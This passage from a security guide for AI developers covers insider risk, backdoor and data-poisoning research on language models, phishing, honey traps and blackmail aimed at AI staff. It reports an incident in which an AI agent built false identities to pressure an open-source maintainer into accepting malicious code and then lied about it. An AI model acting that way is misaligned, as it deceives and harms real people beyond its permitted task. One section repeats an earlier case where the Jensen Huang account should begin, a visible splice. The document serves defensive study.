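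Souly and colleagues found a similar result in later training, with a more harmful behaviour. They trained a finished model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger accompanied them. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. They note that developers often get data for this kind of training from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but add that there is less research on how practical this would be.

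Serious sabotage might take more than 250 documents. Gibberish is easy to learn, and nobody knows whether a subtler behaviour, such as writing faulty code for one customer, would need far more examples. The researchers also put the documents into the data themselves, whereas an outsider would have to get them past the filters. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later training that every commercial model goes through, and earlier studies disagree on this. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained further on clean data.

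Banerjee and Aarne give one example from a commercial model. They report that in 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code collections that DeepSeek used to train R1, and that users could then get round the model's safety rules. Pliny co-wrote the account they rely on. The aim was modest, because people regularly talk models out of their safety rules without a backdoor.

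Banerjee and Aarne describe two newer experiments that are more worrying for anyone who relies on inspecting data. In one, an AI system failed to pick out the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack. In the other, a model acquired a backdoor although neither the trigger nor the unwanted behaviour appeared in its training data. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects either kind of attack. A developer that can't count on inspection to find poisoned data has more reason to limit who can add to the training data.

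### What a hidden loyalty would require

Banerjee and Aarne think systematic political bias is the least worrying kind of concealed behaviour, because testers can find it by repeatedly asking a model about sensitive subjects, though removing it is harder. Simple backdoors are already feasible. The worst case is what they call a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which a model makes its own plans to advance the attacker's interests across many kinds of situations, without waiting for a trigger.

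In June 2026 they judged that no current model could do this. A model would need to understand its own situation, reason well enough to deceive its developers and act independently over long periods, and they considered existing models too weak at all three. But they thought models might soon gain these abilities, so a developer should reassess this judgement for each new model.

Banerjee and Aarne think a sophisticated loyalty differs from a simple backdoor mainly in how capable the model is. An attacker could use the same technique for both, so the staff who could plant a simple backdoor could eventually plant a sophisticated loyalty, and a developer can start protecting those staff now. Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that an outsider could instil a complex loyalty by scattering text on the internet, because this may take more precise control over what the model learns. If they are right,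 an attacker who wants to instil such a loyalty would be especially interested in the people who run later training.

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely ones. They single out executives because a chief executive can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as legitimate work and influence the people who would investigate, and might be tempted to make a very powerful model loyal to themselves. They cite the frauds at Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen as evidence of what concentrated, unaccountable power can lead to. The comparison is fair on motive, but Volkswagen's managers needed engineers to write the software that cheated emissions tests. An executive who can't train a model personally would also need help from staff, who might refuse or report it.

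Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers work directly on data, training and weights, and that their actions attract less attention than an executive's.

### Rank six roles

An AI company can't protect every role equally well, so it has to decide which to protect first. Three estimates for each role are enough for a first attempt: how much harm the worst change someone in that role could make would do, how many other people would see the change before it took effect, and how long the company would probably take to discover it.

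In the invented company below, each change gets three scores, which are multiplied together. The first is for harm, from 1 (a nuisance) to 5 (a ruined or corrupted flagship model). The second is 3 if nobody else would see the change first, 2 if one person would and 1 if several would. The third is 1 if the company would discover the change within a week, 2 if within a month and 3 if it would take longer.

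| Role | Worst change | Harm | Others who would see it first | Time to discovery | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineer | Alters how a safety test is marked | 4 | None | 4 months | 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 |
| Team assistant | Orders a data account for a false contractor | 3 | None | 3 months | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 |
| Team leader at a data supplier | Alters the sample answers that raters follow | 4 | One | 2 months | 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 |
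| Training engineer | Alters the training code | 5 | One | 3 weeks | 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 |
| Release engineer | Alters the system prompt | 3 | One | 1 day | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 |
| Head of research | Orders a harmful change to a training run | 5 | Six | 2 days | 5 × 1 × 1 = 5 |

The head of research ranks last on the list of staff who could corrupt a model, although nobody else on it could order anything worse. She has no login to the training systems, so she would have to explain what she wants to six people who know the subject and might recognise sabotage. The evaluation engineer ranks higher because nobody else reads the marking software, and a wrong result may go unnoticed until the next model's scores look odd.

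The assistant can't train a model, but the IT desk opens an account for any contractor she names and reviews the list once a quarter. She could cause harm without being dishonest, since a convincing email from someone posing as a new contractor might persuade her to name them.

The scores are too rough for the gap between 27 and 24 to mean much, and the order depends partly on the arithmetic. Squaring the harm rating, to give more weight to disasters, moves the training engineer from fourth place to second, while the evaluation engineer stays first. Trying a few such variations shows which roles stay near the top in all of them, and it makes sense to give those priority.

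Small changes in how the company works can matter more than the formula. If a colleague had to check every change to the marking software, the evaluation engineer's score would fall from 36 to 24, which is why approval rules are so useful for jobs like this one. If the release engineer could skip the review, as somebody at xAI apparently did, that score would rise from 6 to 9. If the head of research had an unmonitored private override, a harmful change might stay hidden for months, and her score would be 5 × 3 × 3 = 45, moving her from last place to first.

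Time to discovery is the hardest of the three to estimate. Honest mistakes are a good guide. If an accidental error in the marking software once went unnoticed for four months, a deliberate one could go unnoticed for at least as long. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting samples known to be bad to see whether the data filters catch them. With the agreement of whoever runs the system, a company can also plant a harmless error in a test copy of its marking software and measure how long the team takes to find it.

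The ranking measures what someone in each job could do to a model, and is not a reason to suspect the person who holds the job. The company should tell the staff concerned this, because they will otherwise hear that they are on a list and assume they are under suspicion. They should also get training and support first, because an attacker who understands the company will approach them before their bosses. The finished ranking would save that attacker a lot of work, so very few people should have a copy.

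## Recognise false identities, recruitment offers and honey traps

Staff who could corrupt a model need to recognise an approach, which rarely looks like spying at first. It may begin with a compliment, a job offer or a request for help from someone with a good reason to write. By the time that person asks a clearly improper question, the employee may have a friendship or an income to lose by reporting it.

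### How an approach develops

Suppose an evaluation engineer gives a public talk on how to mark safety tests. A week later a woman who runs a small consultancy praises the talk and offers her $400 to comment on a draft report. The draft is competent. Over the next two months they speak several times, mostly about other things, and then the consultant asks which tests the engineer's company has stopped trusting. In the autumn the consultant offers her $5,000 for a copy of the marking software.

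| Stage | What the other person does | What the employee can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Looks for someone with useful access in talks, papers and job profiles | Usually nothing, or a stranger who knows a lot about their work |
| Plausible contact | Writes as a recruiter, customer, fellow expert or admirer | An identity that rests only on details the stranger has supplied |
| Trust | Offers praise, money or friendship and asks for little | Unusually fast intimacy, a move to private messaging, talk that keeps returning to work |
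| Small request | Asks for something harmless or slightly improper | Pay out of proportion to the task, or a wish to keep it quiet |
| Larger request | Asks for access, secrets or a change to a system | Urgency, reminders of past favours, or threats |

The small request shows the other person whether the employee will keep a secret. It also makes a later refusal awkward, because the employee would have to explain why they agreed before. Someone who wants to sabotage a model might finally ask the employee to add a name to an access list or approve a colleague's change without reading it, and may never ask for a document.

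Most of these signs have innocent explanations. Recruiters routinely flatter people, and many honest consultants pay for advice. A sign is enough reason to check who somebody is, but not to accuse them.

### Phishing and false invitations

Phishing compresses the stages into a few messages. The sender tricks the recipient into opening a harmful file or typing a password into a fake page, and gains the recipient's access without winning them over.

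In May 2024, fewer than ten people received an email from someone who claimed to be having trouble with an AI tool. The American email security company Proofpoint found that all of them appeared to be directly connected to one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name. The sender used a free email account and wanted to reach "technical personnel". Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* adds that the sender promised further details in an attached file.

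OpenAI disclosed in *SweetSpecter* (October 2024) that a suspected China-based hacking group of that name had emailed some of its employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed support. Anyone who opened the attachment would have seen a believable list of ChatGPT error messages while malware installed itself in the background. The malware could take screenshots, copy data and run commands on the computer. An attacker who can run commands on an engineer's machine may be able to do whatever the engineer can do, including altering a training run, without the engineer's knowledge.

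OpenAI says its security systems stopped the emails before they reached company inboxes. But the group also wrote to employees' personal accounts, which company filters do not cover, and OpenAI does not say what happened to those messages. OpenAI also found that accounts linked to the group had asked ChatGPT for variations of a recruitment message and for themes that would interest government employees. It judged that any ability the answers gave the group was available elsewhere.

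It is less clear who sent the emails and why. Proofpoint found traces of Chinese-speaking operators and thought the likely aim was to get non-public information about generative AI, but could not tie the campaign to a particular state objective with high confidence. Neither company suggests that the group meant to sabotage a model.

A careful reader might have distrusted that attachment, but two years later a group that Proofpoint calls TA419 and describes as aligned with China sent first emails that contained nothing suspicious. Proofpoint reported in *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) that the group had impersonated prominent economists and AI experts that July. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026), TA419 wrote first as Lynne Parker, a former deputy head of the White House science office, and then as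 the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. In February it had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

The July emails invited people to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee", which did not exist, or to contribute to a Senate report on export controls. TA419 sent a link only to those who replied. The link led to an imitation of OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service, with a false login window. The page passed the user's password and one-time security code on to Microsoft, so the code gave no protection. Once the login succeeded, the page tried to capture the session cookie, the small file that keeps a user signed in.

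TA419 targeted people at think tanks, universities and law firms, according to ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*, and Proofpoint thinks the aim was to follow American AI policy. These people were not building models, but the method would work just as well on those who do, since a researcher may be pleased to hear from a government committee. Proofpoint advises people to check an unexpected message by another route. In this case, that meant contacting Parker at an independently obtained address before replying.

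A false job offer can lead targets to contact the attacker. In 2020 Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in the United States to acting as an illegal agent of China. He had advertised jobs at a fake consulting company and received more than 400 CVs, about 90% of them from American military and government personnel with security clearances, according to the US Justice Department. He also paid people to write reports for clients he said were in Asia. An AI engineer's CV would be similarly useful because it is likely to describe the systems the engineer works on. Before sending one, an applicant can independently find other staff or clients of the supposed employer and ask them about it.

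### False colleagues: xz Utils and the AI agents

Attackers can also use several false identities at once. Much of the software companies use is open source, meaning anyone can read the code and propose changes. A maintainer, often a volunteer, decides which changes to accept. xz Utils, a program that compresses files on Linux computers, had one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin.

In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to open-source projects. *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier, 2024) quotes an account of the first known contribution, which was to a project other than xz Utils. It replaced a function with a less secure one, and nobody noticed. Tan then sent Collin useful changes for xz Utils, and other strangers began to complain.

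*Timeline of the xz open source attack*, by Cox, a Google researcher, puts the surviving emails in order. On 19 May 2022 a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone was still maintaining a related program. Collin apologised the same day for being slow, and wrote that his resources were too limited and that Tan, who had been helping him privately, might have a bigger role in future. Eight days later a "Jigar Kumar" complained that a change had been waiting for over a month. On 7 June Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer.

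LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* notes that many people now believe the critics were sock puppets, fake accounts made to look like independent people, and that their owner abandoned them afterwards. The Intercept (2024) reported that Tan became co-maintainer and could add code without anybody's approval. In early 2024 xz Utils acquired a hidden way into computers that ran it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March while investigating why remote logins had become slightly slower. Nobody has publicly identified Tan.

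Securelist considers Tan, Ens and Kumar to be three identities that worked together to pressure Collin. If so, the people who made his workload unbearable also supplied the helper who relieved it. Their emails were rude, but impatience is common in open-source projects. A better clue was that several people with no history in the project all wanted the same transfer of authority. An AI developer can look for employees in Collin's position, such as an evaluation engineer who maintains the marking software alone, and give them a colleague before a stranger offers to help.

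In July 2026 an AI agent tried something similar without being told to deceive anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set agents a hacking exercise. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of the exercise. In 10 of them, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

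In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers and created false identities to press one of them to accept the code. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the code contained malware. The agent altered its proposal and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing. It also used a second account to pose as a reviewer who had found the change useful.

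Demir did not realise that he was arguing with an AI agent. Although he was competent and his conclusion was correct, two confident strangers nearly talked him out of it. He recovered because he stopped weighing their opinions and ran the code in an isolated environment, which confirmed that he was right. The maintainer then rejected the code.

AISI urges caution about how far this applies outside its tests. Faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe the exercise had no permitted solution, though it behaved this way in other runs too. AISI also cannot tell how far the agent understood that the people were real. Still, all the activity took place between 25 and 28 July, whereas Tan spent more than two years on xz Utils. The agent failed where Tan succeeded, but such short attempts take little effort and can be repeated many times.

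### How good the evidence for honey traps is

A honey trap is a romantic or sexual relationship begun to obtain information, access or material for blackmail. Many recent claims about honey traps in Silicon Valley go back to an October 2025 article in The Times of London. TechSpot's *Seduction is the new spyware* summarises the article's main claim, that China and Russia send attractive women to seduce American technology workers, and sometimes to marry them and have children with them.

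James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting, the best-known witness, said he was receiving many sophisticated LinkedIn requests from young Chinese women, and that two Chinese women had tried to enter a conference in Virginia without invitations. Neither story includes a seduction or a theft. Trud, a Bulgarian newspaper that also summarised the article, notes that Pamir sells risk assessments to American companies investing in China. Another source, a former counter-intelligence officer who now helps founders get rid of foreign investors, described a Russian woman who had married a colleague at an American aerospace company.

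These people may know of cases they cannot discuss, but they also sell protection against the danger they describe. Readers of The Times could not check how common that danger is. The one criminal case that both summaries describe, the attempted sale of stolen Tesla battery technology, did not involve seduction. TechSpot also reproduces jokes that spread online about rich men with Asian wives. Suspicion of that kind falls on thousands of ordinary couples, and an employee who expects it will be slow to mention a new relationship.

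A first-hand account in The New York Times in December 2026 is stronger. As Key4biz retells it, a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division in a New York gym early that year. She said she came from a town near his hometown in California and shared his love of climbing. He declined dinner. The next day he met her again near his hotel, found the coincidences suspicious and reported them to Google's security team, which later told him she was very probably a spy.

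Google's security staff investigated this particular event. No one has yet publicly identified the woman or charged her, and there is still no sign of what she wanted, so "very probably" is Google's judgement and outsiders cannot test it. Whether or not Google was right, the engineer did well to notice that her story matched his own life too closely and to report it before anything had happened.

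A member of Google's security team also said that suspected honey traps had nearly doubled in a year, many of them aimed at the AI division. Without the starting number, we can't tell whether cases rose from five to nine or from fifty to ninety. Staff also report more cases when they have just heard a warning. According to Key4biz, some companies have discussed no longer sending single men to international conferences. That would be a poor defence, because it would punish people for being unmarried and still send married employees, who may have more to hide.

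In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, people familiar with OpenAI's training said that it warns employees about outsiders who offer money, listen in cafés or attempt seduction. Staff at Anthropic and Google have heard similar warnings. In one OpenAI story, spies sent a blonde woman with champagne to the hotel room of an American diplomat in Russia. When he declined, they sent a red-haired woman, and then a young man. In another scenario, a spy brings a child to a San Francisco playground to befriend an employee who is there with their own child. These stories illustrate what security teams fear, but don't establish how often it happens.

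Courts have convicted people who passed secrets to a lover or through one. Clayton Lonetree, a US Marine who guarded the American embassy in Moscow, began a relationship in the mid-1980s with Violetta Seina, a Soviet woman who worked there. She introduced him to her "Uncle Sasha", a KGB officer. Lonetree gave him information about the embassy and continued after transferring to Vienna, where he confessed to an American intelligence officer in December 1986. A court martial convicted him of espionage in 1987 and sentenced him to 30 years in prison, of which he served about nine.

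Lonetree's case follows the stages closely. Seina made the contact and won his trust, and a second person made the requests. The Marines forbade guards to have relationships with Soviet citizens, so he could not report her without admitting he had broken a rule. The ban probably prevented some relationships, but it also gave him a reason to hide this one while it was still harmless.

### Jensen Huang and Alice Huang

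The most prominent recent allegation concerns Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use to train their models. The case shows how a senior person can misjudge what is worth reporting, although Huang does not build frontier models and nobody alleges sabotage.

Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of China in the United States, used a fake consulting company to find recruits. He posted job advertisements in its name, received more than 400 CVs, and passed those he thought useful to a Chinese intelligence operative. He also approached Americans on a professional networking site and paid some of them to write reports, which he said were for clients in Asia but were in fact for the Chinese government. AI staff who receive similar offers should verify the company and the client independently, and report the approach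 to their security team before sending a CV or accepting paid work.

He acknowledged the relationship, which he said had lasted from late 2024 until about the end of 2025 or early 2026, and admitted that he had not told Nvidia's board. Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026) reports that he described two requests from Alice Huang. She contacted him for information when the authorities in Singapore detained her. He spoke to Nvidia's general counsel, who he believed then contacted the US Commerce Department. She also asked for an Nvidia job in China. He told senators that she did so only after the relationship had ended.

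Until 2025 Alice Huang was a top executive at Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore. Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in contracts in 2024 and 2025 for Nvidia hardware subject to American export controls, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia's Huang denies sharing secrets with suspected China spy*. American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 for possible violations of those controls. Jensen Huang acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed.

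He denies giving Alice Huang sensitive information. He says he did not believe she was a spy and that the American government never warned him about her. Beijing denies that she spied for China, and Megaspeed says its business was lawful. Reuters could not reach her for comment.

Nobody has publicly proved that she worked for an intelligence service, that she began the relationship for that purpose, that he told her anything useful, or that Megaspeed diverted chips. It would be wrong to call the affair a honey trap on this evidence, though it may turn out to have been one. Senators plainly did not believe him, but their disbelief is not evidence. Senator Elizabeth Warren said in her opening statement that the main questions were about Nvidia's profits and national security, not whom he had slept with (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking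 Committee*).

A senator asked Jensen Huang whether anything had raised a red flag, and he said nothing had. A good disclosure rule would not have depended on his noticing one. His involvement with an executive of a major customer was a conflict of interest even if she had no connection with any government. If a company requires everyone, including the chief executive, to disclose a relationship with a person at a customer, supplier or competitor, nobody has to decide first whether that person is a spy.

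### What AI adds to persuasion

Building trust takes time, and until recently an organisation needed one person for every few targets. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), by researchers from AISI, Oxford and elsewhere, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than changed survey answers, because giving costs people money. But persuading someone to donate is still far from persuading an engineer to betray her colleagues, since she could lose her career and her freedom.

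*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting scams, in which criminals spend weeks building affection by text message and then urge the victim to put money into a false investment. Interviews with 145 people who had worked inside such operations suggested that 87% of the labour was routine conversation that AI could take over.

They then ran an experiment in which volunteers exchanged messages for a week with human operators and with an AI agent, without knowing which was which. The volunteers trusted the AI agent more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. Commercial safety filters detected none of the romance-baiting conversations the researchers gave them.

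The 46% is weak evidence of how many engineers would hand over a password, because the experiment was small, the request was harmless, and the volunteers had agreed to take part in research. The comparison with the human operators is more informative, because if a machine does this work at least as well as a person, an attacker can court a hundred employees at once and have a human take over for the few who respond. The old advice to look for clumsy English or slow, generic replies is no longer much use. It is still hard for an AI agent to approach someone in person, at a gym for example, but it can build a relationship online that makes the approach easier for a human.

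### What training can and cannot do

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), the largest field test of phishing training, found little benefit. The researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. They randomly assigned employees to receive different kinds of training, or none, after falling for a message. On average, the failure rate of trained employees was only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of untrained employees. How recently employees had completed the compulsory annual course made no significant difference.

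The wording of the message mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on one about a supposed change to the holiday policy. Most people who reached the training page spent a minute or less on it. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fail later tests, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

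A 1.7-point improvement does little to protect a small team, because an attacker needs to fool only one member. If eight engineers receive the same message and each independently has a 10% chance of falling for it, the chance that at least one does is 57% (1 − 0.9⁸). If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the team's risk falls to 50%.

Technical protection can work even when staff don't notice a deception. ITPro reports that Proofpoint recommends passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key stored on the user's device. The key works only with the genuine website's address, so it would not have worked on TA419's imitation of OneDrive, however convincing the page looked. A developer can require passkeys first for the people who could corrupt a model.

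Passkeys don't protect against a supposed consultant who offers generous pay, so staff still need training, but it should aim to get them to report suspicious messages. If each of the eight engineers has a 30% chance of reporting the message, the chance that the security team receives at least one report is 94% (1 − 0.7⁸). If that report comes quickly, the team can warn the others and lock a compromised account. Ho and colleagues measured whether people fell for messages, so their result does not show whether training can raise the reporting rate to 30%. A developer can find out by recording how long the first report takes in each exercise.

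The training content can be short. Employees should know the five stages and see a few real examples from their own field, including an opening email as harmless-looking as TA419's. They should practise checking an identity through a phone number or address that the stranger did not supply. They also need permission to take their time, because Collin gave way to people who accused him of holding everyone up. Mint lists other habits that OpenAI teaches, such as not wearing the company's logo outside the office and wiping whiteboards. These make it harder to choose a target or overhear something, but they don't help an employee who is already talking to one of these people.

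### How contact reports should work

An employee is more likely to report a strange contact if reporting takes two minutes and involves no accusation. A useful report might read: "A man who says he recruits for a Zurich fund messaged me on Monday. He knew which evaluation I work on, which isn't public. He offered $2,000 for an hour's call. I haven't replied." The security team can ask for more details later. It should also ask the employee to keep the messages, since people who feel embarrassed tend to delete them.

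The company has to tell employees which facts to report, such as an unsolicited offer of money for advice, a new acquaintance who asks repeatedly about work, a request for secrecy, or a close relationship with somebody at a competitor, supplier or customer. These are easier to recognise than "anything suspicious", because an employee who likes a stranger will not be suspicious of them. The rule should ask for no more detail about an employee's private life than is needed to judge the risk. For example, security staff can check whether the person's stated employer exists without asking what happened on a date.

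Reports should go to a named person outside the employee's line of management, with a deputy for holidays and a second route for reports about that person. For a chief executive, the named person should be a security chief who can take the matter to the board without permission. The recipient should answer within a day, even if only to say the contact looks harmless, and tell the employee whether to reply to the contact. Google told its engineer what it had concluded. An employee who hears nothing may reasonably decide not to bother reporting again.

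One report often means little until someone compares it with another. If three engineers each report an invitation to join the same unknown committee, the company can see a pattern that none of them could have seen alone. It can then ask the rest of the team whether they were invited too, including anyone who accepted. People will answer honestly only if the company has promised not to discipline anyone merely for reporting late or after agreeing to a small request, and kept that promise the first time it was inconvenient.

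## Make blackmail and threats safe to report

An odd message from a recruiter is easy to report because the employee has done nothing wrong and risks little by reporting it. Blackmail is harder to report because the employee may have a great deal to lose, and the blackmailer will usually remind them of it. Whether they report the threat depends partly on how they expect their employer to respond.

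### Why one favour leads to another

Coercion works when the victim fears the threatened harm more than the consequences of obeying. Suppose a training engineer lied about his degree on his job application. A stranger has found out and wants him to switch off a data filter for one night. If the engineer reports this, he expects to lose his job. He thinks obeying carries a 5% chance of being caught and prosecuted, which would be ten times as bad as losing his job. Obeying therefore seems half as bad as reporting (0.05 × 10 = 0.5).

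This calculation leaves out the next demand. Once the engineer has switched off the filter, the stranger can threaten to reveal that too, and it is a far worse secret than his false degree. If he obeys five demands with the same 5% risk each time, the chance of getting caught at least once is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), which makes obeying more than twice as bad for him as dismissal. He would have done better to report the first demand and lose his job, but once he has obeyed it, he can't report the stranger without confessing to sabotage.

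The force of the stranger's threat depends on how the employer would react. If the engineer had good reason to believe that only one in five people who report such a threat lose their jobs, he would see a 20% chance of dismissal if he reported it, compared with the 50% chance he expects if he obeys. These numbers are invented, and frightened people don't calculate like this, but an employer can change how the two risks compare by deciding in advance how it will treat people who come forward.

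An employer can't remove every fear that keeps staff from reporting blackmail or threats. It can promise not to dismiss an employee for having an affair, but it can't stop a blackmailer from telling the employee's wife or hurting the employee's parents abroad.

### What a blackmailer can use

Personal secrets can be useful to spies even if they have nothing to do with AI. Randy Watt, who runs a consultancy that assesses security threats, told The Wall Street Journal that people spying on AI companies may also want secrets they can use for blackmail, according to Mint.

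| Source of leverage | What the employee may fear | What an employer can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A personal secret | Exposure to family or colleagues | Promise not to punish private conduct that creates no conflict of interest |
| Debt | Bankruptcy, or violence from a lender | Offer confidential debt advice and emergency loans |
| Addiction | Losing their job or professional reputation | Offer treatment and keep the job open |
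| Stolen personal data | Publication of photographs, messages or medical records | Help staff secure their personal accounts and respond to a leak |
| Relatives within reach | Arrest or injury of someone they love | Find specialist legal help before anyone needs it |
| Past misconduct at work | Dismissal or prosecution | Give staff a way to correct a false CV or admit a broken rule |

In the 1950s, Soviet intelligence officers blackmailed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow. They photographed him having sex with men, which was a crime in Britain at the time, and threatened to expose him. He passed them documents for about seven years, including after his return to London. The Soviets also paid him, so fear may not fully explain why he kept spying. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison in 1962.

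People can be blackmailed over secrets that aren't crimes. Irvin Scarbeck, a married American diplomat in Warsaw, had an affair with a young Polish woman. Polish agents photographed the couple and threatened both of them, and Scarbeck handed over embassy documents. An American court convicted him in 1961. He had reason to fear for her as well as for his career, and a promise to protect his job would have dealt only with the fear for his career.

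Debt often tempts people to sell secrets more than it exposes them to blackmail. Ronald Pelton, a former employee of the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, went bankrupt in 1979. In January 1980 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and, without being blackmailed, offered to sell what he knew. Help with debt may therefore prevent some voluntary betrayals as well as some coerced ones.

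Stolen data can save a blackmailer months of work. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people. The records included forms on which applicants for security clearance had listed relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past drug use. An AI developer that collects similar details about its staff would create a similar target, which is a good reason to collect little and delete it early.

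### William Sebold told the consulate

William Sebold, a German-born mechanic, had worked in American aircraft factories and become a US citizen in 1936. In 1939 he visited his mother in Germany. According to the FBI's history of the case, German intelligence officers pressed him to return to the United States as a spy, and he agreed because he feared reprisals against his relatives.

Somebody had stolen Sebold's passport, so he had an ordinary reason to visit the American consulate in Cologne. There he secretly told the staff about the demand and offered to work with the FBI. When he returned to New York, the FBI gave him an office with a hidden camera and ran a radio station that sent messages to Germany in his name. The investigation led to the conviction of 33 members of a German spy ring.

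Sebold had already agreed to the Germans' demands when he went to the consulate. If the officials there had treated that agreement as treason, they would have lost their best source. He also reported before he had given the Germans anything useful, so he had little to confess. An AI developer shouldn't ask an employee to deceive a blackmailer as Sebold did. That work is dangerous, and only the police or a security service should arrange it, and only if the employee freely agrees.

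### Excluding gay staff from the US government

Employers can also try to prevent blackmail by excluding people who might be vulnerable to it. The United States government tried this with gay people. In 1950 a Senate committee declared them unsuitable for government jobs, partly because foreign spies could blackmail them. President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 made "sexual perversion" a ground for exclusion in 1953. Historians estimate that at least 5,000 people lost their jobs.

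The evidence was poor from the start. David K. Johnson's *The Lavender Scare* (2004) describes how the committee relied on the case of Alfred Redl, an Austro-Hungarian intelligence officer who had spied for Russia before the First World War. Russia paid him a great deal, and it is doubtful that he was recruited through blackmail. The committee found no American who had betrayed secrets because someone threatened to reveal that he was gay.

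Later research didn't support the policy either. The Crittenden report, a US Navy inquiry, found no data in 1957 showing that gay personnel were a greater security risk than others. In 1991 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin, working for PERSEREC (the Pentagon research centre that also produced Herbig's studies), reviewed 117 cases of espionage by Americans since 1945. He identified six of the spies as gay, about 5%, and found that none of them had spied because of blackmail.

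This is an imperfect test, because the government had dismissed many gay employees, which left fewer for a foreign service to blackmail, and some spies may have concealed both their sexuality and the threat. Vassall's case shows that this kind of blackmail could work. But many gay people stayed in government by keeping quiet, and the policy of dismissing them gave blackmailers a powerful threat. Frank Kameny, an astronomer whom the US Army's map service dismissed in 1957, argued for years that the government was creating the blackmail risk it claimed to fear.

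Joseph Alsop's experience supports Kameny's argument. In 1957, Soviet agents photographed Alsop, an American newspaper columnist, with a man in a Moscow hotel. He refused to cooperate, told the American ambassador, who was a friend, and left the country. The Soviets got nothing from him, but J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, told senior officials his secret. Alsop kept his column, but a diplomat who made the same report would probably have lost his job.

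The US Civil Service Commission dropped its general ban on employing gay people in 1975, and in 1995 President Clinton barred agencies from denying a security clearance solely because of sexual orientation. An AI developer can make the same mistake with debt, mental illness or relatives abroad. If it dismisses everyone who admits to one of these, the affected employees who remain will be those who are best at hiding it.

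### Threats and violence against AI staff

Most publicly reported threats against AI staff have come from angry or unwell individuals who made no secret demand. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, according to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn down the building. No one was hurt.

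Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. He faces two federal charges, over explosives and an unregistered firearm. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that he also faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder.

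He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. His state lawyer called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and says he was suffering from acute psychosis. The district attorney said in the spring that she had seen no evidence of mental illness. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that by July a court had heard he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyer was not pursuing this. A preliminary hearing was then set for 19 August.

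Police have considered whether he had help, and searched for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call is thin evidence of a conspiracy, and the federal account of the attack mentions no foreign state. Two years before the attack, he had been active on an online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, another critic of the industry, both condemned the attack, according to FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*.

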